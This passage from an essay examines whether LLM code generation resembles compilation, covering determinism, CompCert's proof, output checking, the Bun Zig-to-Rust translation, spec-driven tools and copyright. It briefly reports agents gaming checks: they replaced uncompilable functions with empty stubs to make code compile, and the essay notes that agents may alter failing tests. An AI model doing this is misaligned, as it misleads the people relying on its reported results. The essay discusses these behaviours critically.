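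The date, the folder and the profile can fairly be counted as inputs too, and a compiler given exactly the same inputs will normally give the same output. By the same reasoning, the server in the Feynman experiment was deterministic, as Thinking Machines acknowledges, because it would have given the same answers if all its users had sent the same requests. In both cases the output varies because of inputs the person did not choose. In practice, though, a programmer can keep a folder's name the same but can't control what a company's other customers ask.

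Some compilers have used chance deliberately. The first FORTRAN translator, for example, ran a random simulation to help assign index registers. This part of the translator, written by Lois Haibt, divided the program into blocks of instructions that always run from beginning to end, then simulated the program's path through them, choosing at random where the path divided. Programmers could help by adding `FREQUENCY` statements estimating how often each branch would occur. The translator counted how often the simulation reached each block and used the counts to keep the most frequently used values in registers. A simulation like this can be repeatable if it always starts from the same random numbers, so FORTRAN's output may not have varied. But even if the counts had differed each time, the programs would have calculated the same results, only a little faster or slower.

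STOKE, a research optimizer from Stanford University, went much further in 2013 by making random changes to machine code. It mostly keeps changes that bring the code closer to being both correct and fast, then tries to prove that the final version does the same job as the original. Two runs can easily produce different programs. This is similar to genetic programming, except that STOKE can check its results against the original code.

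In *Nondeterminism's not the problem* (May 2026), Isaac Vando imagines an ordinary compiler that picks registers at random and concludes that it would be "just as useful as before". Security work that depends on the compiler producing identical files each time would suffer, but most programmers would hardly notice.

### What CompCert guarantees

Programmers can ignore such variation because a compiler is supposed to preserve meaning, and for one compiler there is a proof that it does. CompCert translates C into machine-level code. Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France wrote it together with a mathematical proof of its correctness, which they checked with a program called Coq. In words, the main theorem is that if CompCert produces a program from a safe source program, everything the compiled program can do is something the source program allows. In symbols:

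```
For all S and C:
  if Compile(S) = C and S is safe,
  then Behaviors(C) ⊆ Behaviors(S)
```

S is the source program and C is the compiled one. A behavior is everything a program reads and writes, and whether it finishes or runs forever. "Safe" means that the source never does anything the C language leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array. The theorem uses ⊆ ("is contained in") instead of an equals sign because the C language leaves some decisions to the compiler. In `f() + g()`, for example, either function may run first, so the source has two permitted behaviors and the compiled program needs only one of them.

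The theorem covers every safe source program, including those nobody has written yet. It does not guarantee that CompCert will compile a given program or that the output will be fast, and it does not cover the assembling and linking that follow.

The theorem would be just as useful if the compiler's output varied from run to run. Someone could give the compiler a second input, r, for random choices, and prove the same thing about Compile(S, r) for every value of r.

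With a perfectly repeatable LLM in place of the compiler, S might be the request "Write a program that adds two numbers and prints the sum." The theorem depends on Behaviors(S), but nobody has defined it for this request. For instance, it isn't clear whether the program may print 5.0 instead of 5. So one cannot state the theorem, let alone prove it. Repeatability only ensures that everyone who types the same request gets the same program, including any mistakes in it.

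Translating from one programming language to another avoids part of this problem, because the source program does have defined behaviors. The theorem then makes sense, but nobody knows how to prove it for an LLM. Leroy's group could prove things about each step of CompCert because people had designed each step for a specific purpose, whereas an LLM's behavior comes from billions of numbers set by training.

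Most programmers use compilers that have no such proof either. They trust a compiler because its language has a definition and many people have used and repaired the compiler. Vando's example is the 892-page Java Language Specification, which lets people identify a compiler's mistakes, as FORTRAN's manual did. Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, adds that a reliable compiler is both a piece of code and the product of a whole community.

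None of this prevents an LLM from writing a compiler. *AI Won't Eat Compilers* (2025) argues that it is not feasible to replace compilers with LLMs, or with compiler code that an LLM generates on demand. But Carlini's agents wrote a C compiler once, and it then ran without them. In *Fragments* (May 2026), Fowler passed on an anonymous account of a group that had copied the behavior of the GNU compiler for COBOL in 70,000 lines of Rust in three days. Such compilers can run deterministically even though chance affected how they were written.

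### Checking the output instead of the generator

If nobody can prove that a generator is always right, it may still be possible to check each thing it generates. Suppose a checker accepts a program C for a specification S only when it can establish that

```
Behaviors(C) ⊆ Behaviors(S)
```

Every accepted program then has the same guarantee as CompCert's output, whether it came from a compiler, an LLM or a random number generator. CompCert itself uses this method when deciding which values to keep in which registers. Leroy's group left this hard problem to code they had not proved correct. Code they had proved correct then checks the answer, and CompCert stops if the check fails.

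Finding the larger of two numbers was the earlier example of a program extracted from a proof. For the same task, an LLM might produce `if a > b then a else b` on one run and use `≥` on another. Both programs satisfy the specification, and a proof checker can confirm this for every pair of numbers. It would never accept `if a > 6 then a else b`, even though that program passed the three tests in the earlier example.

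Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tried this on a large scale in 2025. They gave LLMs formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that an automatic checker would accept. The LLMs succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in the language Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus, which checks Rust programs, and 27 per cent in Lean. The sets of problems differed, so the figures are a poor guide to which language is easiest. LLMs have also become much better at formal proof since then. The failures were less harmful than wrong answers usually are, because the checker rejected them.

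With a good checker, variation in an LLM's output becomes an advantage. An LLM with a 40 per cent chance of success on each attempt will succeed at least once in five attempts 92 per cent of the time, if the attempts are independent. (On a hard problem they often aren't, because the same difficulty causes them all to fail.) If a perfectly repeatable LLM failed on the first attempt, it would fail in the same way each time it was given the same request. *From Failing to Passing* argues similarly that if a small change to a request's wording can turn a correct program into an incorrect one, another may do the reverse.

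A proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong. Test cases like those GPT-5 wrote for the 43 requirements can give people concrete examples for checking whether a formal specification matches what they want.

Most software has no formal specification, so programmers use weaker checks such as an ordinary compiler, though a program that compiles may still do the wrong thing. In *What happens if you give a compiler to an LLM…*, LLMs of many sizes worked on 699 tasks with and without seeing error messages from the C compiler GCC. Seeing the messages raised the share of programs that compiled by between 5 and 79 percentage points, depending on the model, and some small models did better with the compiler than larger ones did without it.

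Tests check behavior, but only for the cases they include. They also protect less when the same agents write both the code and the tests, since an agent can repeat its misunderstanding in the test or change a test that fails. Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, summarizes Matteo Vaccari's proposal to keep tests as readable tables of data, which people can inspect and agents cannot easily alter unnoticed. The same page quotes a developer, Cindy Sridharan, who uses 70 per cent of her daily tokens to verify changes and at most 30 per cent to create them. In July, Fowler (2026) summarized in *Fragments* a Thoughtworks report that likewise concluded that the bottleneck has moved from generating code to verifying it.

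### Translating Bun from Zig to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in detail how LLMs translated a large program from one programming language to another. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, in the language Zig. Mistakes in managing memory kept causing crashes and leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. In May 2026, agents running Anthropic's Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days under Sumner's supervision. He priced the tokens at about $165,000 and estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he had reasons to present the project favorably, but he also describes what went wrong.

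He wanted Rust that looked as if a machine had converted it line by line from the Zig, rather than a fresh design, so that the old program could serve as the specification.

1. Sumner discussed with Claude for about three hours how to express each common Zig pattern in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide.
2. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections.
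3. Up to 64 agents at a time worked through some 16,000 errors from the Rust compiler.
4. They then corrected the program until it passed Bun's existing tests on every supported system.

The tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on both the old Bun and the new one. On one version of Linux, they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any of the tests.

The weaker checks could be passed without translating the code. When Sumner asked the agents to get all the parts to compile, they began replacing functions that would not compile with empty ones. He changed the instructions to the reviewing agents, but even without that change, the tests would have exposed any empty function they used.

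The new version passed all the tests but still had 19 known regressions, places where something that used to work no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means different things. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program always runs whatever is inside its parentheses. Rust's `debug_assert!` disappears from the released version of a program, along with everything inside it. One of these assertions contained a call that added a file to a list used by Bun's development server. The debugging version of the new Bun still added the file, but the released version did not, so the server sometimes failed to update a page. In another case, an agent left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed.

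Meaning preservation rules out these failures. A correct compiler from Zig to Rust would have kept the call to the development server, because the Zig program required it. Sumner had very good evidence that the translation was faithful, but no guarantee. By July he had fixed all 19 known regressions, but others may have escaped notice. Still, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had been using the Rust version since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) found the new Bun's version number in his copy of Claude Code.

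Repeatability hardly mattered for this job, because Sumner needed only one good translation. A second run would surely have produced different Rust, but his team now edits the Rust directly and has no reason to translate the Zig again. Few projects could copy the method safely, because few have so many tests that don't depend on the language the program is written in.

### Fowler's argument and the best reply to it

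Fowler's remark about moving "sideways into non-determinism" comes from a 2025 essay, *LLMs bring new nature of abstraction*. A blog post, *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, quotes his main example. He could compile a FORTRAN function a hundred times and "the result still manifested the exact same bugs", but he cannot store his prompts and expect the same behavior each time he uses them. A few months later, in *Some thoughts on LLMs and Software Development*, Fowler (2025) compared this with other kinds of engineering. Structural engineers build in tolerances for variations they cannot measure, and he suggested that programmers might now be working in a non-deterministic world too.

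Vando's post is the strongest reply, although it does not mention Fowler. Vando argues that non-determinism is not the real difference, because removing it from LLMs would not make their code as trustworthy as a compiler's output, and adding it to compilers would not make them untrustworthy. Vando concludes that programming languages have semantics, or defined meanings, and prompts do not. Giving prompts defined meanings would turn them into something like a programming language, and an outside tool would still have to check that the LLM's code matched those meanings.

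This seems right about trust, and it explains Fowler's example better than he does. The hundred identical bugs are useful because the programmer can trace them to a line of FORTRAN whose meaning is known. If an LLM repeated the same bug a hundred times, the programmer could reproduce it easily but might find nothing in the prompt to correct.

Fowler's concern remains serious for anyone who keeps only the prompts and regenerates the program after every change, since each new version may behave differently and must be checked again. Even if the same prompt always produced the same program, editing the prompt might change parts of the program that the edit was not meant to affect. Anyone working this way therefore also needs stability, or tests thorough enough to catch unintended changes.

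Most programmers avoid this difficulty by keeping the generated code. The blog post that quotes Fowler observes that the non-determinism ends once somebody saves the LLM's output and uses it. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* uses the term "repository of determinism" for the text that programmers rely on to define exactly what a program does. That text was machine code until people came to trust compilers, when it became source code. It is still source code for most people who program with LLMs.

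In *But LLMs are not deterministic!*, Haldar argues more generally that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts, and that much in computers already varies from run to run, so programmers can use specifications, tests and human review to make LLMs dependable too. This is a good argument that non-determinism is manageable, but a less convincing defense of the comparison with compilers, because compiler users seldom have to build those safeguards themselves.

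Repeatability would also be an odd requirement for automatic programming, since researchers in genetic programming, which relies on chance, kept using the term for their goal. Even Ershov's 1970s meaning, which requires a proof of correctness, allows a generator that works by chance if it supplies a proof that a checker accepts.

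## Can a request in English be a program's source?

English can't yet replace code as the source of most programs. A compiler's user can delete the compiled program, because the source contains everything the compiler needs to build another that does the same job. An English request leaves out some details, which the LLM fills in when it generates the code, so someone who keeps only the request may get different details next time. Agents have rebuilt small pieces of software from written records, but in one case the records were more than three times as long as the code. Developers who write specifications mostly keep the code as well.

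### Two programs from one description

EvalOctal, a program that Rich and Waters wrote in several notations, shows how much a short description can leave open. In English, they ask for the decimal value of an octal number, with or without blanks around it, in a string (a piece of text), or −1 if there is no such number.

They point out that this doesn't specify the type of the output, whether the number may have a sign, or what should happen if it is too large for the computer to represent. Their own version in the language Pascal returns an integer, rejects signs and lets large numbers overflow. An LLM might reasonably produce this in Python:

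```
import re

def eval_octal(s):
    m = re.fullmatch(r" *([0-7]+) *", s)
    return int(m.group(1), 8) if m else -1
```

The pattern in quotation marks accepts any number of blanks, then one or more digits from 0 to 7, then any number of blanks. The last line reads the digits in base 8. Another version might differ only in allowing a minus sign:

```
    m = re.fullmatch(r" *(-?[0-7]+) *", s)
```

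| Input | Result without the minus sign | Result with it |
|---|---|---|
| "17" | 15 | 15 |
| "2.6" | −1 | −1 |
| "-17" | −1 | −15 |
| "-1" | −1 | −1 |

Both programs fit the English description, but they return different results for "-17". Rich and Waters wanted −1 for this input, for a reason shown in the last row. If negative numbers are allowed, −1 is both the value of "-1" and the signal for failure, and the rest of the program has no way to distinguish the two. A careful programmer could work this out, but the description also allows the second version.

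Overflow can cause the same trouble without a minus sign. The octal number 177777 is 65,535 in decimal, but it comes out as −1 on a computer whose 16-bit integers wrap around. Python's integers have no such limit, so the problem would appear only if somebody asked for the program in another language.

A precise version has to settle all of this. Rich and Waters wrote one in a restricted English with defined terms. It gives the types of the input and output and the exact pattern of blanks and digits. Even for a function this small, the description is longer than the Python code, and it still omits overflow. In the exchange they imagine, the system points out that the largest integer is 32,767, and the user replies that the function should return −1 for anything larger. Later the user asks for an optional minus sign, and the system warns that −1 may no longer be distinct from the valid results.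 The user would then need another way to report failure.

### Can a requirement be complete?

Someone patient enough could specify what EvalOctal should return for every possible string, but Rich and Waters argued that nobody can specify everything a user wants from a program. Their example is withdrawing money from a cash machine. The customer inserts a card, enters a password, chooses an account and an amount, and takes the cash. This description leaves out the layout of every screen and receipt, where the bank stores the passwords, how it prevents fraud by its own staff, and how fast the machine must respond. A complete requirement would list every possible error by the customer, the machine, the communication lines and the bank's computer, with the right response to each. The user also wants the program to be efficient, easy to modify, cheap and ready soon, and has to trade these aims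 against each other.

People sometimes defend complete requirements by comparing them to legal contracts. Rich and Waters reply that contracts work only when both parties act in good faith, because a party who wants to cheat can always do so without breaking the letter of the agreement. They conclude that an automatic programming system must also act in good faith by making reasonable assumptions about whatever the user left out.

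This is convincing about what users want, but a program's source only has to determine what the program does. A programming language has rules that nearly always settle this, even for cases the programmer never considered. The Pascal version of EvalOctal, for example, skips only spaces, so it rejects a number with a tab in front of it. In the English description, it is unclear whether a tab counts as a "blank".

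### Dijkstra's objection and a reply

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979), in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, argued that formal notation makes precision possible. He wrote that since the first computers, people had complained that the machines carried out instructions containing obvious mistakes, and had hoped for more sensible machines that understood ordinary language. Dijkstra doubted that this would make programming easier, because giving the machine more of the work also changes how much work it takes to communicate with it, and a badly chosen interface can add work on both sides.

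His main evidence was the history of mathematics. By his account, Greek mathematics got stuck because it remained verbal and pictorial, and modern mathematics needed the symbols of people like Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz. With those symbols, schoolchildren can do what once took a genius. He therefore thought people should see formal notation as a privilege, not a burden. Its few simple rules exclude much nonsense, whereas ordinary language makes it easy to produce statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

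EvalOctal supports his view. "Return the value, or −1 if there isn't one" sounds just as sensible when the numbers can be negative, but −1 could then mean either the value −1 or no value. In Rust, a programmer can declare that a function returns either an integer or nothing, and the compiler rejects code that treats the result as if it were always an integer.

Marc Brooker gives the best reply in *On the success of 'natural language programming'* (2025). He is an engineer at Amazon Web Services, which makes one of the tools described below, so he has an interest in the answer. He accepts that English is ambiguous but argues that almost all programs have always started from requests in ordinary language. Programmers cope by using common sense and asking questions, such as whether a "daily average" means the mean or the median. He argues that the specification emerges from this conversation,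 so people who expect an LLM to turn one messy request into a perfect program misunderstand the process. He expects people to keep using code or mathematics where exact answers matter, and admits that a wrong answer may not be obvious.

Brooker is right about how programs begin, but that doesn't show that anyone can keep the English and discard the code. Companies whose programmers worked from conversations with customers kept the code, and few would have relied on the meeting minutes alone.

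### Guessing well and refusing to guess

LLMs do well at the good-faith guessing that Rich and Waters wanted. CodeSpeak's *Spec-Driven Code Evolution*, which introduces a tool for generating code from English, assumes that much code consists of details people wouldn't need to spell out to each other. A specification can be shorter than the code because the LLM supplies the details the person left out. CodeSpeak says its specifications are a fifth to a tenth as long as the code, and gives an example in which 23 new lines of specification produced 221 new lines of code.

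Guessing what the programmer meant would be a fault in a compiler. If a C program uses a variable that nobody has declared, the compiler must report an error. If it guessed which variable the programmer meant instead, the programmer would have to read the machine code to learn what the program did.

Common sense can't fill some gaps. Trail of Bits gives the example of an addition that could overflow. The developer may have known that the inputs would always be small, or may have needed the result to wrap around to zero because other code depended on it. Only someone who knows what the developer intended can tell which is true.

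An LLM could ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous. To test whether models do, *ClarifyCodeBench* gives them ambiguous tasks and requires them either to write code or to ask one question. According to *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026), coding agents often fill gaps with their own assumptions and have trouble recognizing that information is missing, even when asking would improve the result.

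A longer specification doesn't necessarily change an LLM's guesses. In *Measuring What a Specification Determines*, Grynets, Kostetskyi and Lyashkevych (2026) had three LLM implementers translate 75 pieces of database code from Oracle's system to PostgreSQL, with and without a specification of 18 documents. The specification raised the share of output that loaded without errors from 72 to 97 per cent, but agreement among the implementers rose only from 83.1 to 83.8 per cent. In a separate comparison with a live Oracle database, 19 of 42 checks gave the correct result both with and without the specification.

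Grynets and colleagues also told the implementers to stop and report any question the specification didn't answer, but this made no measurable difference. The position of a rule did seem to matter. The implementers followed it 23 per cent of the time when it was in a closing paragraph and 42 per cent when it was in the main decision table, whereas a C compiler doesn't skip a line because it is in a less prominent place. Repeated runs on part of the material varied by about 14 percentage points, so smaller differences mean little. The study also covered only one kind of work, database migration.

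The implementers probably agreed so often without a specification because they had the same habits. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that separately generated programs tend to fail on the same inputs, especially at extremes such as the largest permitted value. So a request may be ambiguous even if several LLMs interpret it the same way, and their interpretation may be wrong.

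### Tools that put the specification first

Since 2025, several companies have offered tools for specification-driven development, in which a person and an agent write a specification before the agent writes the code. The tools' makers often compare this approach to the arrival of compilers. For example, Brooker introduces Amazon's tool Kiro in *Kiro and the future of AI spec-driven software development* by recalling the programming languages of the 1950s and 1960s.

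Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at Thoughtworks, tried three of these tools. In *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, Böckeler (2025) distinguishes three ways of treating the specification:

- **Spec-first:** people write it for one task and may then discard it.
- **Spec-anchored:** they keep it and update it as the feature changes.
- **Spec-as-source:** they edit only the specification and never touch the code.

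Only spec-as-source treats English the way a C programmer treats C, and only one of the three tools attempted it.

Kiro produced separate documents for requirements, design and tasks. Böckeler considered it mostly spec-first, and too elaborate for small jobs. When she asked it to fix a minor bug, it produced four "user stories" with 16 acceptance criteria.

GitHub's *What is Spec-Driven Development?* claims that specifications "become executable" with its tool, Spec Kit. Böckeler found that Spec Kit created a separate branch of the project for each specification, which suggested that a specification lasted only as long as one change. It also produced so many repetitive documents that she would rather have reviewed code. In one test, the agent mistook notes about existing classes for new requirements and generated the classes again.

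Tessl, then in private testing, went furthest. Each specification corresponded to one file of code, which began with a comment warning people not to edit it. Böckeler still got different code when she generated it several times from the same specification. She could make the results more repeatable by making it more specific, which reminded her how hard it is to write a complete specification. She also compared spec-as-source to the model-driven projects of her early career, and wondered whether it might combine their inflexibility with the non-determinism of LLMs.

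On a Thoughtworks podcast about eight months later, Böckeler still found the word "spec" "super fuzzy". People used it for anything from a detailed prompt to 50 files. She had also seen an AI decide whether a program needed a database, because the specification was too vague.

CodeSpeak began with a strong version of spec-as-source. In a March 2026 Hacker News thread, Andrey Breslav of CodeSpeak wrote that if code means whatever people mainly work with, specifications will become code and CodeSpeak will become a compiler. But the tool had a command for correcting the code without changing the specification. Anyone who used that command had to keep the code, because the correction existed nowhere else.

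The company changed course in July. In *What's next for CodeSpeak*, Breslav (2026) reported that hundreds of users had taught it "a simple truth: people don't want to write specs". Most had agents generate them, which he thought largely defeated the purpose, because the specification was supposed to record what a person wanted. CodeSpeak is retiring its command-line tool and plans instead to extract requirements from the prompts people already write. This is one company's experience, but it carries weight because the company had good reason to hope that people would want to write specifications.

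### Rebuilding code from its specification

The strongest case for English as source is that people could change the specification and generate the program afresh, without repairing old code. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) puts it in symbols:

```
A0 = G(S0),   A1 = G(S1)
```

S0 and S1 are the old and new specifications, G is the generator, and A0 and A1 are the resulting programs. The new program comes from S1 alone, so it may look nothing like the old one. The paper presents this as a consequence of its approach rather than as its main experiment. It also allows people to regenerate only the affected parts of a large system.

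*Disposable Implementations* (Treude, 2026) describes the closest thing to a direct test. Thomas Bartz-Beielstein deleted a 239-line module from a forecasting library and had Claude Opus 5.5 rebuild it three times from records of its purpose, design decisions and public interface, and a set of evaluations. All three versions passed all 37 evaluations. However, the records and evaluations took up 805 lines, 3.4 times as many as the module. Without the 453 lines of evaluation code, the records were still longer than the module.

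In *AfterVibe*, Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) ran a larger experiment on changes to existing software. They started with 72 changes that developers at their company had made in conversation with an AI assistant. An LLM read each conversation and the finished code and wrote a specification. A second agent, which saw neither, then tried to make the same change from the specification. Of the 68 attempts they could grade, 54 per cent passed all three kinds of check: tests, a list of expected behaviors, and an LLM's overall judgment. Revising the weaker specifications up to three times and keeping the best version raised the average score from 5.06 to 5.74 out of 6.

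The developers' own summaries of their changes scored only 4.23 when used as specifications. One summary described a tool for deleting leftover records but didn't mention that a failure to read a record should count separately from a failure to delete it, and the agent combined the two. The longer specification gave each failure its own code, and the agent working from it kept them separate.

These results show that, under favorable conditions, English can describe most of a change to a program. The agents could learn a great deal from the surrounding code, which was still in place. The specifications also contained, on average, 39 per cent of the distinctive names and values in the code they described. A version that copied 63 per cent scored higher, and one that copied 24 per cent scored lower. Some of the success therefore came from including pieces of the code in the English.

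Treude uses an imaginary service to illustrate another risk. After a failure, somebody adds a safeguard to the code that retries a transaction, but never documents or tests it. Agents that rebuild the service from its specification will leave the safeguard out, and the new version will still pass every test. Rebuilding may not save money either, because existing code can also become cheaper to maintain. In an informal experiment that Treude cites, tidying up a 17,000-line file cut the text an agent had to read for a later change by 83 per cent.

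*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues more confidently that if an agent can regenerate itself from a specification, the specification is what people should review and improve. It cites OpenAI's million-line Codex repository as a case where the code can be regenerated and the specification is the lasting part. But the engineers built the repository through successive pull requests, which is how people develop code they intend to keep.

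### What developers keep under version control

Version control systems record every saved version of a project's files, so they are good evidence of what developers consider worth keeping. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, collected 470,795 specification files from about 73,000 public projects on GitHub. They studied 266 active and popular projects more closely and interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built tools for spec-driven development.

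Some interviewees kept a "living" specification up to date as the system changed. Others wrote a new specification for each change and kept the old ones as a record, and a few discarded specifications once the code was finished. Most of the toolmakers kept living specifications, while the users were divided. In the 266 projects, 81.5 per cent of the specification files had only one recorded commit, or saved change. That figure understates how often people revise them, because moving a file to a new folder hides its earlier history. But in projects using OpenSpec, the most common tool, specifications of finished changes outnumbered living ones by about three to one. Most of these files are therefore more like old work orders than source code.

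The specifications also contain a lot of programming. OpenSpec and Spec Kit advise leaving out how the software should work internally, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 78 per cent of the files include such detail. Three-quarters of those files name particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. In an extreme case from the Hacker News thread *Automatic Programming*, dugmartin's specification included an implementation plan "with full code", so the agent started with much of the code already written.

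Detail like this helps an agent but goes out of date whenever somebody reorganizes the code. The specification also goes out of date through small changes, because many developers skip it for bugs and urgent repairs and just prompt the agent. In an example from Agarwal and colleagues, the specification requires a user's session to expire after 30 minutes, but the code allows 60. The agent may have departed from the specification, or somebody may have decided on 60 later and changed only the code. An automatic check can detect the mismatch, but a person has to decide which of the two is wrong. A C programmer never faces this choice, because a compiled program that doesn't do what its source requires is always the one at fault.

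## Does the name change who gets credit or bears responsibility?

The name "automatic programming" has little effect on who owns LLM-generated code or who is responsible for it. Under copyright law, open-source project policies and aviation rules, the answers depend mostly on facts such as how much of the work a person did and whether anyone checked the result. The name matters more for credit, because no authority decides who can take pride in a program.

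People argue over the label partly because comparing an LLM to a compiler affects who gets credit and who bears responsibility. Nobody lists a C compiler as co-author of a program, so if an LLM is the same kind of tool, its output seems to belong entirely to the person using it. Nobody expects a programmer to read a compiler's machine code either, so someone who took the comparison literally could claim the LLM's code as their own and also decline to check it.

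### What "mine" can mean

In the antirez post where he proposed the name, Sanfilippo asks people to stop saying "Claude vibe coded this software for me". He writes that code he generates under his own close guidance is "my code, my output, my production", and that he and his readers can be proud of it. He anticipates the objection that the LLM's skill comes from other people's work. He calls pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text, "our collective gift", and thinks people who use it are not appropriating anything.

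Commenters in the Hacker News thread *Automatic Programming* took "mine" in several senses. norir read it as a claim to sole credit and preferred to call the code a collaboration. They compared Sanfilippo to an opera composer who gives the librettist a rough story and then takes credit for the libretto. The comparison fits someone who supplies only an outline, which is closer to what Sanfilippo calls vibe coding. It is less fair to someone who tells the LLM how to write particular functions, though that person still has not written every line.

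jakkos objected on behalf of the programmers whose code trained the LLMs. Many had said that they did not want this, and had chosen their licenses before LLMs existed. jakkos had also seen LLMs produce code recognizably copied from a book or blog post, with nearly the same comments and variable names, and thought that users should at least credit such sources. reidrac was blunter: "Is not a gift if it was stolen." Sanfilippo had already answered for himself. Willison quotes a post from earlier that month in which he felt "great to be part of" the training data, because he had spent his life trying to democratize code. But he could speak only for his own code. The compiler comparison doesn't help him here, since a programmer can usually find out who wrote the source and libraries that went into a compiled program.

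rvz asked whether Sanfilippo would be first in line to accept accountability when the code failed, since an LLM cannot be. They pointed to an outage in which an LLM had put a wrong keyword into code it was reorganizing, and every test had passed. Although rvz meant this as a disagreement, it supports part of Sanfilippo's claim. If only a person can answer for the code, it has to be somebody's. reidrac accepted ownership on exactly this condition, that the code is yours "as long as you're responsible for it".

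Labels affect how much responsibility people seem to accept. When someone says they "vibed" a program, rtpg hears an admission that the code will feel like a first draft, and wishes people would improve the work instead of apologizing for it. Sanfilippo's term makes that excuse harder to use, but it doesn't make anyone check their code.

### Copyright in generated code

US copyright practice treats source code and the machine code compiled from it as two forms of the same program, so whoever owns the source also owns the compiled version. A compiler may rearrange the program, but it adds nothing that the law regards as creative. If a generator adds creative material, its makers may have a claim. Bison, a free program that does the same job as yacc, copies a sizable piece of its own code into every parser it generates. Its makers once allowed people to use those parsers only in free software,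 but later added a license exception to allow their use in other software.

The main official guidance on AI output is the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025). It says that using AI as an aid does not affect copyright, and that material generated entirely by AI has none. It also concludes that prompts alone do not give a person enough control to be the author of the output, at least with the technology generally available in January 2025.

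The reasoning draws on cases about people who hired others. In one, a customer gave a printer detailed instructions for rescaling and printing a collection of maps. The court held that the customer was the author, because a person can delegate work that is "rote or mechanical transcription". In another, from 1989, a court held that someone who supplied the idea for a program was no more its author than someone who supplied the disk.

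A compiler is more like the printer, and an LLM is usually more like the hired programmer. In the earlier adding program, for example, the LLM supplied the on-screen prompts and the decimal numbers. The Copyright Office makes the same point with an image it got by asking an AI system for a cat in glasses reading a newspaper, among many other details. In the image, an unrequested human hand holds up the newspaper.

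The U.S. Copyright Office bases authorship on "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome", though it treats the variety of outputs from one prompt as a further sign that the user lacks control. Jackson Pollock could not predict where every drop of paint would land, but he controlled the work by choosing the colors and layers and moving his own body to apply them. By the same reasoning, making an LLM perfectly repeatable would not make its user an author.

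Effort spent on prompts does not create ownership either. The report compares revising a prompt many times to rolling dice again. A person can own their later changes to the output, their creative selection and arrangement of the generated parts, and material they put in that remains recognizable in the output. For example, the Office registered an artist's claim to the parts of a hand-drawn illustration that were still visible after an AI system had made it look realistic. A programmer who wrote a module and had an LLM extend it could presumably claim their original lines in the same way. A commenter in the Hacker News thread, heavyset_go, was therefore right about prompts but went too far in suggesting that only later changes by a person can create ownership.

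Three law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag, had urged the Office to go further. If a person's instructions are detailed enough for the output to reflect their original conception, they argued, that person should be its author. This would suit Sanfilippo better, but copyright does not protect ideas, procedures or methods of operation, so the ideas, which he values most, would be unprotected even if he had written every line by hand.

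Courts have not yet settled how much direction is enough to make someone an author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held that a machine cannot be an author. Stephen Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the court to consider it, according to the opinion quoted in The Fashion Law's *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026.

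*Allen v. Perlmutter* raises the question more directly. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make an image with the AI system Midjourney, then edited it in Photoshop. According to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Copyrighting AI and Art*, he argues that photographers get copyright even when chance affects their pictures, so the Copyright Office is holding AI users to a stricter standard. The government replies that his prompts were ideas and Midjourney determined how they were expressed, and that he could have registered his Photoshop work if he had disclaimed the rest of the image. Both sides had finished their written arguments by mid-2026 and were waiting for a ruling.

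O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote* applies these principles to coding agents. It suggests that programmers probably own modules they substantially redirected and probably don't own code they accepted verbatim, but that ownership of anything in between is unclear. This is a reasonable guess, though some redirection may not count, because telling an agent to try another design may still be only an idea.

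Registering such code is easy. Bloomberg Law's *AI Makes Securing Copyright Protection for Software Code Tricky* notes that an applicant can exclude AI-generated source code from the claim without marking which lines those are. Proving in court that somebody copied the human part could be much harder. Anthropic, which promotes how much of its software AI writes, faced a similar problem when it accidentally published the source of Claude Code and asked for copies to be removed. Mondaq's *AI Code Leak Exposes the Fault Lines of Copyright* reports that within hours a developer had used AI to translate the whole program into Python. Translating a program that people wrote ordinarily requires their permission, as translating a novel does. If an LLM wrote most of the program, the company might first have to show which parts its employees created.

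Canadian law may create a similar difficulty. The Canadian law firm Lenczner Slaght (2026) cites an old case in which a court held that making suggestions to the person who drafts a work does not make someone its author. Someone accused of copying the code could argue that the developer had only made suggestions to the LLM.

Calling the LLM a compiler would add little to any of these disputes. The U.S. Copyright Office says that whether a system assists human creativity or substitutes for it depends on how someone uses the system, "not on its inherent characteristics".

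### Rules for open-source contributions

Open-source projects accept changes from outsiders and often rely on volunteers to review them. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) links a growth in contributions to the ease of generating code. Projects have responded with different rules. The analyst firm RedMonk compared the policies of 86 open-source organizations and sorted them into those that permit AI contributions, those that ban them, and those that are undecided.

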